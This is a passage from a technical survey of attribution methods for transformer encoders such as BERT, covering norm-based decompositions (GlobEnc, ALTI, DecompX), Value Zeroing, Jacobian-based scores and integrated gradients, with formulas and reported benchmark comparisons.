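The bracket is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Layer normalisation then splits in the same way:

$$u_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_{i \leftarrow j} + \text{bias terms}, \qquad u_{i \leftarrow j} = \gamma \odot \frac{y_{i \leftarrow j} - \mu(y_{i \leftarrow j})}{\sigma(y_i)}$$

This is exact, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means and every part has the same divisor, $\sigma(y_i)$. But it doesn't predict what would happen without token $j$, because the divisor depends on all the tokens, so removing one would rescale the other tokens' parts. Mickus, Paperno and Constant similarly warn in *How to Dissect a Muppet* that the terms in their decomposition of BERT's embeddings add up exactly but are not independent.

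The context-mixing ratio compares what a position takes from other positions with what it keeps of its own:

$$r_i = \frac{\left\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} u_{i \leftarrow j} \right\rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_{j \ne i} u_{i \leftarrow j} \right\rVert + \lVert u_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

The table shows how the average ratio changes as the calculation takes in more of the layer.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
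|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a fixed half for the residual connection, as in rollout | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths and the actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after the first normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

A BERT-base layer mixes in much less context than rollout assumes, mainly because attention's output is short compared with the vector it is added to. The value and output matrices shrink vectors on average, and much of the attention goes to vectors that are already short. The learned scale $\gamma$ then reduces attention's contribution slightly further. The ratio varies with model size, from 37% in the smallest BERT that Kobayashi and colleagues tested to 15% in BERT-large. It also varies by token. In the middle and upper layers of BERT-base, it was 19–30% for mask tokens, which the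 model must predict from context, and 15–20% overall.

Such differences can change attribution scores considerably. In the two-layer example used for rollout, token a's score was about 1.6 times token b's when attention had half the weight. If attention's weight were 0.19, token a's score would be about 3 times token b's.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that the ratio understates how contextual BERT is. After the first layer, the residual vector already contains information from other tokens, yet the ratio counts all of it as the position's own. A ratio of 18.8% therefore describes only one attention step, and the final vector may contain much more context than this figure suggests.

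### GlobEnc: the second normalisation and rollout

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the calculation to the end of the layer and then across layers. They included the second residual connection and the second normalisation, but left out what the feed-forward network adds to each token's vector, because a nonlinear function doesn't split into a sum. With $\gamma'$ as the scale of the second normalisation, a token's contribution to the layer's output is approximately

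$$\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j} \approx \gamma' \odot \frac{u_{i \leftarrow j} - \mu(u_{i \leftarrow j})}{\sigma\big(u_i + \mathrm{FFN}(u_i)\big)}$$

The feed-forward network still affects the divisor. The lengths $\lVert \tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert$ form an $n \times n$ matrix for each layer, and GlobEnc multiplies these matrices as rollout does. It doesn't add an identity matrix, because the lengths already account for the residual connections.

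To evaluate the method, Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on three classification tasks: labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and classifying hate speech (HateXplain). They compared the [CLS] row of each method's final matrix with gradient saliency, calculated here by multiplying the derivative of the class score by the token's input vector and taking the length of the result. The table gives average rank correlations over the validation sentences, with all layer scores combined by rollout.

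| Layer scores | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, fixed half for the residual (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured share for the residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, no residual | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, fixed half for the residual | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
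| The same, plus the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| GlobEnc (both normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Vector lengths and the actual residual account for most of the improvement. Combining layers also matters. On SST-2, GlobEnc's scores had a correlation of 0.41 when taken from layer 12 alone and 0.77 after rollout.

Oddly, the result drops from 0.73 to −0.21 when the calculation includes only the first normalisation. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few entries of the learned scales are extreme, and that where one normalisation has an unusually large entry, the other tends to have a small one. They suspect that the two partly cancel. As an invented example, suppose the contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 2), and ignore the subtraction of the mean. A first scale of (5, 1) turns them into (5, 0) and (0, 2), which reverses their order by length. A second scale of (0.2,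 1) restores the original vectors. A method that includes only the first scale measures the lengths before the second corrects them. This problem doesn't explain the low context-mixing ratio, which was already 22.3% before the first normalisation.

These methods take little compute. Computing all the weight-based and length-based scores for 256 SST-2 sentences took five seconds in total, while computing layer-by-layer scores from gradients took about two hours on one graphics card.

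### ALTI: distance to the output vector

Length ignores direction. Suppose a position's output is (4, 1), the sum of three contributions:

| Contribution | Length | Manhattan distance to (4, 1) | ALTI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = (3, 1) | 3.16 | 1 | 1 |
| q = (0.5, 4) | 4.03 | 6.5 | 0 |
| r = (0.5, −4) | 4.03 | 8.5 | 0 |

By length, q and r rank above p, although they almost cancel and p supplies most of the result. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore score a contribution by how close it comes to the output. Their method, ALTI, uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries:

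$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert u_i \rVert_1 - \lVert u_i - u_{i \leftarrow j} \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_{k} \max\big(0,\ \lVert u_i \rVert_1 - \lVert u_i - u_{i \leftarrow k} \rVert_1\big)}$$

Here $\lVert u_i \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $u_i$, which is 5 in the example. Contributions whose distance exceeds this sum score zero. Ferrando and colleagues chose this distance measure because Euclidean length squares each entry, which gives a few extreme entries too much influence. ALTI then combines the layers by rollout.

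Whether distance is better than length depends on what we want to measure. If the normalisation stays fixed, the length of a contribution is exactly how far the output moves when that contribution is removed from the sum. Removing q would move the output by 4.03, further than removing p. ALTI instead measures how closely each contribution resembles the result, so it would score q at zero even though the output depends on it.

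Ferrando and colleagues tested the methods by removing the highest-scoring tokens, up to half of the text, and averaging the fall in the predicted class's probability. For BERT on SST-2, the fall was 0.074 with standard rollout, 0.174 with GlobEnc, between 0.199 and 0.223 with five gradient-based variants, and 0.317 with ALTI. Most of ALTI's advantage comes from using distances instead of lengths. Lengths taken after the first normalisation gave 0.134, Euclidean distance gave 0.300, and Manhattan distance, which ALTI uses, added only 0.017. Including the second normalisation in ALTI made almost no difference, so the collapse in the GlobEnc experiment seems to be specific to lengths rather than common to all scores taken after that normalisation.

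### DecompX: the feed-forward network

Leaving out the feed-forward network is a large omission. Mickus and colleagues split BERT-base's embeddings into parts from the input vectors, attention, the feed-forward networks and the biases, and measured each part's share by its dot product with the whole embedding. The feed-forward share was 0.4 or more in most layers, while attention's share never averaged above 0.3. They also tried to replace each feed-forward network with the best-fitting linear map, which would have made the split easy, but the maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained.

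Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, found a way to split the nonlinear step. Each unit inside the network receives a number $S$, which is the sum of the tokens' contributions $c_k$, and outputs $\phi(S)$. DecompX draws a straight line from the origin through the point $(S, \phi(S))$ and gives each token the same slope:

$$c_k \;\longmapsto\; \frac{\phi(S)}{S}\, c_k$$

The new contributions add up to $\phi(S)$ exactly. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, arrived at a split from another direction, by applying Integrated Gradients to each unit with a baseline of zero. The two rules are the same, apart from the treatment of biases, since $\phi(0) = 0$:

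$$c_k \int_0^1 \phi'(tS)\, dt = c_k\, \frac{\phi(S) - \phi(0)}{S} = \frac{\phi(S)}{S}\, c_k$$

Contributions that sum exactly to the output can still miss a token's effect. For example, some units pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. If two tokens contribute 2 and −3 to such a unit, then $S = -1$, the output is 0 and the rule assigns both tokens 0, even though the output would have been 2 without the second token. BERT uses a smoother function, but roughly the same thing happens.

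DecompX also stops using rollout. It keeps a separate vector $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ for what each original input token $k$ has contributed to each position $i$, and passes all of them through every layer. At the start, each position holds only its own token. The attention step then becomes, leaving out the biases,

$$a_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^h\, x_{j \leftarrow k} W_V^h W_O^h$$

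The residual connections and normalisations split as before. Rollout turns every vector into a positive number before combining layers, so when two contributions from the same word arrive by different routes and cancel, it counts both towards the word's importance. DecompX adds the vectors, so these contributions cancel as they do in the model. The biases belong to no token, so DecompX divides them among the tokens according to the absolute value of each contribution's dot product with the bias. This division is a convention, but it matters because the biases made up as much as 23% of BERT-base's output embedding in Mickus and colleagues' analysis.

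The result is one vector per token, $s_{\leftarrow k}$, and these add up to the final embedding. A user can measure their lengths or apply a target to them. Modarressi and colleagues pass them through the classifier, which gives signed scores that add up to the class score. The same idea works for search, because

$$\cos(s, t) = \sum_{k} \frac{s_{\leftarrow k} \cdot t}{\lVert s \rVert\, \lVert t \rVert}$$

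Each term is a token's signed share of the similarity to another text, which rollout cannot provide. Word pieces are also easy to merge, since the vectors for "ai", "##lm" and "##ents" add up to a vector for "ailments". Storing the vectors takes a lot of memory, however. A 512-token text in BERT-base needs 512 × 512 vectors of 768 numbers at every layer, which is about 0.8 gigabytes at 32 bits per number, and four times that inside the feed-forward network.

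To compare methods, Modarressi and colleagues replaced each method's highest-scoring tokens with mask tokens and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. They averaged this drop over different proportions of masked tokens.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 |
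| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 |

Not all of this lead would carry over to a plain embedding. When Modarressi and colleagues removed one part of DecompX at a time, removing the classifier hurt results most, more than removing the feed-forward network or the biases. GlobEnc and ALTI don't include the classifier, so their scores don't distinguish a word that supports the predicted class from one that supports another. Even without the classifier, the feed-forward network and the biases, carrying vectors through the layers did better than GlobEnc's rollout.

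### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* takes a different route and measures each layer by experiment. Its method, Value Zeroing, removes what one token supplies to attention and checks how far the layer's outputs move. For each layer:

1. Run the model normally and keep the layer's inputs, attention weights and outputs $\tilde{x}_i$.
2. Choose a token $j$ and set its value vector $v_j^h$ to zero in every head.
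3. Recompute the rest of the layer with the original attention weights, including the residual connections, normalisations and feed-forward network. Call the new outputs $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$.
4. Record the cosine distance $C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \tilde{x}_i)$ for every position $i$.
5. Repeat for every token, and scale each row of $C$ to add up to 1.

Going through all tokens and layers takes roughly as much compute as $n$ forward passes. No part of the layer needs its own formula, so the nonlinear function causes no difficulty.

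The queries and keys stay intact because changing them would combine two effects. If a position attends to three tokens with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, zeroing the second value vector leaves $0.2v_1 + 0.3v_3$. Deleting the token would make the softmax redistribute its weight and give $0.4v_1 + 0.6v_3$. The output would then change both because the second token was missing and because the weights on the other two had doubled.

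Value Zeroing falls between the attention-based methods and those that measure effects. Like leave-one-out scores, it measures how much an embedding changes when something is removed, but it does so within one layer, and the position whose value vector it zeroes may already hold information from several words. In the last layer of a model with [CLS] pooling, $C_{1j}$ is the actual change in the final embedding caused by hiding position $j$ from [CLS] in that layer. Attributing that change to the input words still requires rollout, with its assumptions about how layers combine.

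The evaluation used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the verb must be "do" rather than "does" because the cue word "pictures" is plural. The 2,138 test sentences covered agreement between verbs and their subjects, between words such as "these" and their nouns, and between pronouns such as "themselves" and their antecedents. BERT chose the right form for the masked word 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% afterwards, so it must have used the cue words. A good importance score for the masked position should therefore be high for those words.

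In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the cue words a larger share of the score than the other attention-based methods. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Using vector lengths was clearly better, but adding the residual connection and first normalisation made it look as if BERT hardly used the cues. GlobEnc and ALTI also did poorly when applied to single layers without rollout.

A second test trained classifiers to read singular or plural from the masked position's vector in each layer. If a layer draws on the cue word, its output should make the number easier to read. Across layers, the classifiers' success correlated with the cue word's score at about 0.65 for Value Zeroing and 0.10 for raw attention, but −0.96 for gradient × input before fine-tuning. The paper concludes that gradients are unreliable for studying single layers. The negative correlation could also arise from gradients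 working as they should. As the number information moves to the masked position, the prediction depends less and less on what remains at the cue word's position, so a gradient taken in an upper layer should fall.

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, used Value Zeroing on short biographies in which several words reveal a person's gender. To fill in a masked pronoun, BERT relied mostly on the first such word, often the person's name, whereas GPT-2 relied mostly on the last. To check this, they replaced a cue's value vectors with those from a version of the text about someone of the opposite gender, and measured how much the probability of the right pronoun fell. Replacing the same cues caused the largest falls. Vector lengths gave similar results to Value Zeroing, while raw attention and rollout showed no clear pattern.

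### Why GlobEnc does well on one test and badly on another

The BLiMP experiment also compared whole-model scores with blank-out scores like Abnar and Zuidema's. The table shows those results alongside results from the GlobEnc experiment and Ferrando and colleagues' removal test. All the scores use rollout to combine layers. The first two columns of numbers are rank correlations and the last two are falls in probability, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

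| Layer scores | Gradient saliency, SST-2 | Blank-out, BLiMP (before / after fine-tuning) | Removal, SST-2 | Removal, subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.24 | −0.10 / −0.07 | 0.074 | 0.108 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.19 / 0.14 | not tested | not tested |
| With residual | 0.73 | 0.03 / −0.05 | not tested | not tested |
| With first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.08 / −0.17 | 0.134 | 0.273 |
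| GlobEnc | 0.77 | −0.01 / −0.09 | 0.174 | 0.251 |
| ALTI | not tested | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.317 | 0.372 |
| Value Zeroing | not tested | 0.26 / 0.31 | not tested | not tested |

Raw attention does poorly when tested against either gradient saliency or blank-out, and including vector lengths improves it. Including the residual connection raises the correlation with gradient saliency from 0.44 to 0.73 but lowers the correlation with blank-out from 0.19 to 0.03. GlobEnc is the best method when tested against gradient saliency but no better than chance against blank-out.

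Both the task and the yardstick changed between these experiments, so they can't show which change explains the different results. On SST-2, GlobEnc beats raw attention in removal tests as well as against gradients, so its success there isn't just due to the use of gradients as the yardstick. It also clearly beats raw attention on subject–verb agreement, a task much like BLiMP, so the type of task alone is unlikely to explain its failure on BLiMP. However, the agreement sentences came from Wikipedia and were more varied than BLiMP's.

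How agreement is scored may matter more. A removal test depends mainly on whether a method finds the most important tokens, while a rank correlation counts the order of every token, including those with almost no effect. In a ten-token sentence with one decisive word, a method that always put that word first and ordered the other nine at random would have an average correlation of 0.27. Value Zeroing's 0.26 and 0.31 are close to this, so it could be finding the cue word and little else. Blank-out scores also have a sign, since removing a distracting word can raise the probability of the right answer. None of the methods in the table can show that.

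Gradient saliency is also an imperfect yardstick. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that different gradient methods often disagree, and recommends testing on tasks where the important word is known in advance. The version used to evaluate GlobEnc multiplies the gradient by the input vector and takes the length of the result, so it could agree with GlobEnc partly because both scores are lengths that grow with the size of a token's vector. In *DecompX*, Modarressi and colleagues criticise the whole-model test of Value Zeroing for relying on rollout and using a naive metric. In each of these papers, the new method came first on the test its authors chose. Until someone compares all the methods on the same models and tests, GlobEnc's 0.77 is best read as agreement with one gradient method, not as a measure of faithfulness.

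### When normalisation comes first

The formulas so far assume BERT's order of operations. In a pre-norm encoder such as ModernBERT, leaving out biases, the attention step becomes

$$u_{i \leftarrow k} = x_{i \leftarrow k} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}^h\, g_j(x_{j \leftarrow k})\, W_V^h W_O^h, \qquad g_j(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(x_j)}$$

A token's earlier contribution, $x_{i \leftarrow k}$, now passes along the residual path unchanged, and normalisation rescales only the copy used as input to attention. The feed-forward step works the same way. Any score for the final embedding also has to include the normalisation after the last layer. BERT's pair of opposing normalisations on the residual path no longer exists in this form, so GlobEnc's results about including one or both of them don't transfer.

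Kobayashi and colleagues applied their 2023 analysis to both designs, using BERT for post-norm and GPT-2 for pre-norm. They compared the contribution matrices before and after each component and measured the change as 1 minus their rank correlation. Normalisation changed the matrices by 0.27 on average in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2, and the feed-forward networks by 0.21 and 0.15. The largest feed-forward effects were in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT but in the early layers of GPT-2. These differences may not come from where normalisation is placed, since GPT-2 also has a different training task and can attend only to earlier tokens.

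*DePass* (2025) applies this approach to larger, pre-norm models that generate text. As DecompX does for BERT, it carries one vector per token through the model, with the attention weights and feed-forward activations held fixed. Unlike DecompX, it divides each feed-forward unit's output among the tokens using a softmax over their contributions to the unit's input. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a unit whose output is 1, DecompX's rule gives them 3 and −2, while the softmax gives them about 0.99 and 0.01. Both pairs add up to 1, but the softmax hides the fact that the tokens' contributions had opposite signs. In tests on Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by gradients, raw attention or rollout. When the test kept only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally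 well.

Value Zeroing needs no new derivation for a pre-norm model, because it recomputes the layer in whatever order the model uses. Amirzadeh and colleagues ran it the same way on GPT-2 and BERT.

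## Measuring a word's effect on the final embedding with gradients

Value Zeroing measures changes within one layer, so it still needs rollout to trace the last layer back to the input words. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input number changes slightly. Standard software can calculate gradients through all the layers at once, from the final embedding back to a token's input vector.

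### The Jacobian as a sensitivity score

Write $x_k$ for the input vector of token $k$, and treat vectors as columns. The Jacobian of the final embedding $s$ for that token is the $d \times d$ matrix of derivatives

$$(J_k)_{ab} = \frac{\partial s_a}{\partial x_{kb}}$$

If the input vectors change by small amounts $\delta_k$, the embedding changes by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} J_k\, \delta_k$$

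To rank the tokens, we need one number per matrix. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm, $\lVert J_k \rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If we add independent random noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to every entry of $x_k$, the root-mean-square length of $\Delta s$ is about $\varepsilon \lVert J_k \rVert_F$. For example, if $J_k$ has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, its norm is 5, and noise with standard deviation 0.01 typically moves the embedding by about 0.05.

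The gradient norm measures sensitivity and has no sign. It also can't separate sensitivity to a word from sensitivity to its position in the sentence, because BERT's input vector is the sum of token, segment and position vectors, and the derivative with respect to each is the same.

### Words in several pieces

"Ailments" has three blocks, $J_3$, $J_4$ and $J_5$, one for each piece. We can add their norms, take the norm of the three blocks joined side by side, or apply them to one joint change of all three pieces:

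$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \lVert J_k \rVert_F, \qquad \big\lVert [J_3\; J_4\; J_5] \big\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{k=3}^{5} \lVert J_k \rVert_F^2}, \qquad \Big\lVert \sum_{k=3}^{5} J_k\, \delta_k \Big\rVert$$

To compare them, suppose every vector has a single entry. Let the derivatives be 3, −2 and −1 for the pieces of "ailments" and 4 for "vanished".

| Rule | ailments | vanished |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of norms | 6 | 4 |
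| Norm of the joined blocks | 3.74 | 4 |
| Same change of 1 to every piece | 0 | 4 |

The sum of norms is an upper limit on how far the embedding moves when every piece moves by one unit, reached only if all the effects line up. The joined norm describes the effect of independent noise in all the pieces. It is still biased towards split words, since three pieces with equal norms score 1.73 times as much as one. Only the joint change allows the pieces' effects to cancel, as they do here.

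A joint change requires a choice of $\delta_k$. Adding the same amount to every piece is arbitrary, so a more meaningful choice is the difference between the word's input vectors and those of a replacement, such as mask tokens. With mask tokens, the result is a linear estimate of the effect of masking the whole word. Forward-mode differentiation carries a chosen input change through the model alongside the normal computation. It gives this estimate in one pass per word, or three passes for "her ailments vanished", without building any Jacobian. But replacing a word's vectors is a large change, and a derivative measured at the original sentence may predict its effect badly.

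### Hidden token attribution and the cost of Jacobians

Brunner and colleagues used the same norms for their measurements of how BERT mixes tokens, and named the method hidden token attribution. The share of input token $k$ in the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is

$$c_{ik}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\big\lVert \partial x_i^{(\ell)} / \partial x_k \big\rVert}{\sum_{m} \big\lVert \partial x_i^{(\ell)} / \partial x_m \big\rVert}$$

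With [CLS] pooling, the shares for position 1 after the last layer are the Jacobian scores of the final embedding, rescaled to sum to 1. With mean pooling, a user has to differentiate the mean itself, because averaging the shares of all positions would not account for effects that cancel between positions.

Brunner and colleagues found that a token's nearest neighbours contributed most to its vector at every depth they compared, although the share from distant tokens grew in later layers. Pascual and colleagues found that the gradient method agrees closely with attention weights inside single heads. They attribute part of the remaining difference to the gradient being only a local, first-order approximation.

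A backward pass gives the gradient of one output number with respect to all inputs, so a class score needs one pass, while the full Jacobian of BERT-base's 768-number embedding needs 768. For a 512-token text, that Jacobian holds about 300 million derivatives, or 1.2 gigabytes at 32 bits each. In their GlobEnc experiments, Modarressi and colleagues needed two hours to compute gradient maps for 256 sentences, compared with five seconds for the attention-based maps. However, they computed more than the Jacobian of one embedding. They differentiated every position's output with respect to every position's input in each layer, then multiplied by the input vectors. For $n$ tokens, this takes roughly $n$ times as many backward steps per layer as a single [CLS] vector needs.

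Random directions make Jacobian norms much cheaper. Draw a vector $r$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and compute the gradient of the single number $r \cdot s$. For each token this gives $J_k^{\top} r$, and its squared length is right on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\, \big\lVert J_k^{\top} r \big\rVert^2 = \lVert J_k \rVert_F^2$$

One backward pass therefore gives an estimate for every token. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses this technique for Jacobians between neighbouring layers. If the entries of $r$ are normally distributed, the average over 50 directions has a standard error of at most 20% of the squared norm, so 50 passes can replace 768 when the differences between words are large.

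### Why an embedding's similarity to itself has no gradient

A tempting shortcut is to store the original embedding $s$, define the target as $\cos(s, s')$, where $s'$ is the embedding of the current input, and ask for the gradient at the original sentence. This gives zero for every token. The derivative with respect to $s'$ is

$$\frac{\partial \cos(s, s')}{\partial s'} = \frac{1}{\lVert s' \rVert} \left( \frac{s}{\lVert s \rVert} - \cos(s, s')\, \frac{s'}{\lVert s' \rVert} \right)$$

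At $s' = s$ the cosine is 1 and the two terms in the bracket cancel, leaving a zero vector. The chain rule multiplies this vector by each token's Jacobian, so all the scores are zero. This happens because cosine similarity is at its maximum there, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its maximum. Squared Euclidean distance also has zero gradient at $s' = s$, where it reaches its minimum, and plain Euclidean distance is not differentiable there.

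The mistake is easy to miss because rounding errors leave tiny non-zero scores, and dividing them by the largest one produces a convincing heat map. Checking the size of the gradients before rescaling reveals the problem.

The first effect on the cosine appears at second order. Split a change $\Delta s$ into a part along $s$, with signed length $p$, and a perpendicular part $\Delta s_\perp$. Then

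$$1 - \cos(s, s + \Delta s) = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + t^2}}, \qquad t = \frac{\lVert \Delta s_\perp \rVert}{\lVert s \rVert + p}$$

For small changes $p$ is negligible beside $\lVert s \rVert$, and $1/\sqrt{1+t^2}$ is close to $1 - t^2/2$. Hence

$$1 - \cos(s, s + \Delta s) \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta s_\perp \rVert^2}{2 \lVert s \rVert^2}$$

For $s = (4, 3)$, which has length 5, a perpendicular change of length 0.5 gives an approximate distance of $0.25/50 = 0.005$. The exact distance is 0.00496. Doubling the change roughly quadruples the distance.

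### Targets with a usable gradient

The approximation also provides one remedy. Remove from each Jacobian the part that only lengthens or shortens the embedding, and use the norm of what remains:

$$\frac{\lVert P J_k \rVert_F}{\lVert s \rVert}, \qquad P = I - \frac{s s^{\top}}{\lVert s \rVert^2}$$

This score is the norm of the Jacobian of the unit-length final embedding with respect to the token's input vector. If we add noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ to the input vector, the expected cosine distance between the original and perturbed embeddings is about $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the square of the score.

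To study one property of the text, one can instead fix a direction $u$ and differentiate $u \cdot s$, which takes one backward pass and gives signed results. The direction can come from a classifier trained to predict the property from the embedding. *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* uses such classifiers on the mean of a layer's token vectors. It multiplies the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to this mean by each token's vector in that layer. For verb tense and the object's grammatical number, "##s" was among the highest-scoring tokens. For sentence length, [SEP] and full stops dominated in the higher layers. These scores are for one layer's token vectors, which already contain context, so they don't show which input words the property came from.

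If $t$ is the embedding of a second text, the gradient of $\cos(s, t)$ with respect to $s$ has length $\sin\theta / \lVert s \rVert$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and $t$. It is zero only when $s$ and $t$ point in the same or opposite directions. The sine is 0.8 at a similarity of 0.6 but only 0.14 at 0.99. This geometry makes the gradients small for near-duplicates, so comparing raw scores between pairs of texts would be misleading. Comparisons between words of one text are unaffected because the factor $\sin\theta / \lVert s \rVert$ is the same for all of them.

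### Gradient times input

Let $f$ be any scalar target, and let $g_k = \partial f / \partial x_k$ be its gradient with respect to token $k$'s vector $x_k$. Gradient times input scores the token by the dot product $g_k \cdot x_k$. The score estimates how much $f$ would fall if the vector shrank to zero, assuming that the gradient stayed constant. A negative score means that the token lowers $f$, by this estimate.

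Software often returns the separate products, one per vector entry, and leaves the user to combine them. The mean gives the same ranking as the sum. The L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, can give a different one. Here are three invented tokens with two entries each:

| Products $g_k \odot x_k$ | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.4) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
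| (−0.3, −0.3) | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0.42 |

The first token ranks highest by L2 norm, although its effects nearly cancel. The third token has a negative effect on the target, but its L2 score is higher than that of the second token, which has a positive effect.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the choice between the mean and the L2 norm matters. They gave multilingual classifiers translations of the same sentence pairs and correlated the scores of matching words across languages. They argue that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs. For scores based on the top class, gradient times input had a correlation of 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm. For Integrated Gradients, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.61. The L2 norm also matched human highlights better for gradient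 times input, with an average precision of 0.65, compared with 0.40 for the mean.

These results are strong evidence that the L2 norm gives a stable ranking, but weaker evidence that the ranking is faithful. In the same test, the L2 norm of a layer's activations reached 0.70 without using the prediction. L2 norms may therefore agree across translations because they reflect stable properties of words. When Zaman and Belinkov removed words that gradient times input scored highly, the probability fell by a similar amount on average with the mean (0.29) and the L2 norm (0.31). A user who needs to know whether a word raises or lowers a similarity score has to use the sum or the mean, because the L2 norm is never negative.

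Normalisation can also make the sum meaningless. ModernBERT normalises each token's input vector before the first layer, and layer normalisation gives practically the same output for $x_k$ and $2x_k$. Scaling the raw input vector therefore doesn't change $f$, so $g_k \cdot x_k$ is close to zero for every token. The same happens in BERT if $x_k$ is the sum of the token, segment and position vectors, because BERT's code normalises that sum too. The L2 norm doesn't reveal this, because large products can add up to zero. Using the vectors just after this normalisation as the input avoids the problem.

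### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the original sentence can be zero even for a decisive word. Suppose the target is $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ and both inputs are 1. This is like a review with two damning words, either of which would be enough to determine its class. The sum is 2, well above the limit of 1, so small changes to either input don't affect $f$ and both gradients are zero. This problem is called saturation, and multiplying the gradients by the inputs doesn't fix it because the products are also zero.

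*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages slopes along the straight line from a neutral baseline input $r$ to the real input, $x(\alpha) = r + \alpha (x - r)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The score of token $k$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (x_k - r_k) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x(\alpha))}{\partial x_k}\, d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the rate at which $f$ changes along the path is the sum over tokens of $(x_k - r_k)$ times the gradient at that point. Integrating both sides gives

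$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_k = f(x) - f(r)$$

This property is called completeness. In the saturated example with a baseline of zero, both gradients are 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each input scores 0.5 and the total is 1. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful. If the target is similarity, for example, a word with a score of 0.2 contributes 0.2 to the difference in similarity between the text and the baseline.

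The path also solves the zero-gradient problem, because the gradient of the target $\cos(s, s')$ is zero at the original sentence but generally not at earlier points on the path. The scores add up to one minus the similarity between the sentence's embedding and the baseline's, so they show which words move the embedding from the baseline's to the sentence's.

Computers replace the integral with an average over $N$ points. For $f = x^2$ between 0 and 1, evaluating the gradient at $\alpha = 1/N, 2/N, \dots, 1$ gives $1 + 1/N$ instead of 1, an error of 2% with 50 steps. Evaluating it at the middle of each interval gives exactly 1 with the same number of points. A transformer is far less smooth than $x^2$, so $N$ has to be increased until the sum of the scores is close to $f(x) - f(r)$. Even then, individual scores can be wrong, because their errors can cancel in the total.

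Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but how that sum is divided between words depends on the baseline. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. Each input scores 0.5 from the baseline (0, 0), but the scores are 0.25 and 0.75 from (0.5, 0), where $f$ is also 0. Both pairs sum to 1, as completeness requires, and nothing in the mathematics makes one baseline more neutral than the other.

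For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests using vectors of zeros as the baseline. These work badly when a normalisation layer follows, because the model's output stays nearly the same along almost the whole path and changes abruptly near the baseline, where evenly spaced steps can miss the change. Padding or mask tokens are common alternatives. A token that is the same in the text and the baseline always scores zero, so keeping [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline assigns the whole difference to the words. The points between the baseline and the text are mixtures of token vectors that correspond to no text, and the model was not trained on them.

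### Integrated Jacobians for pairs of texts

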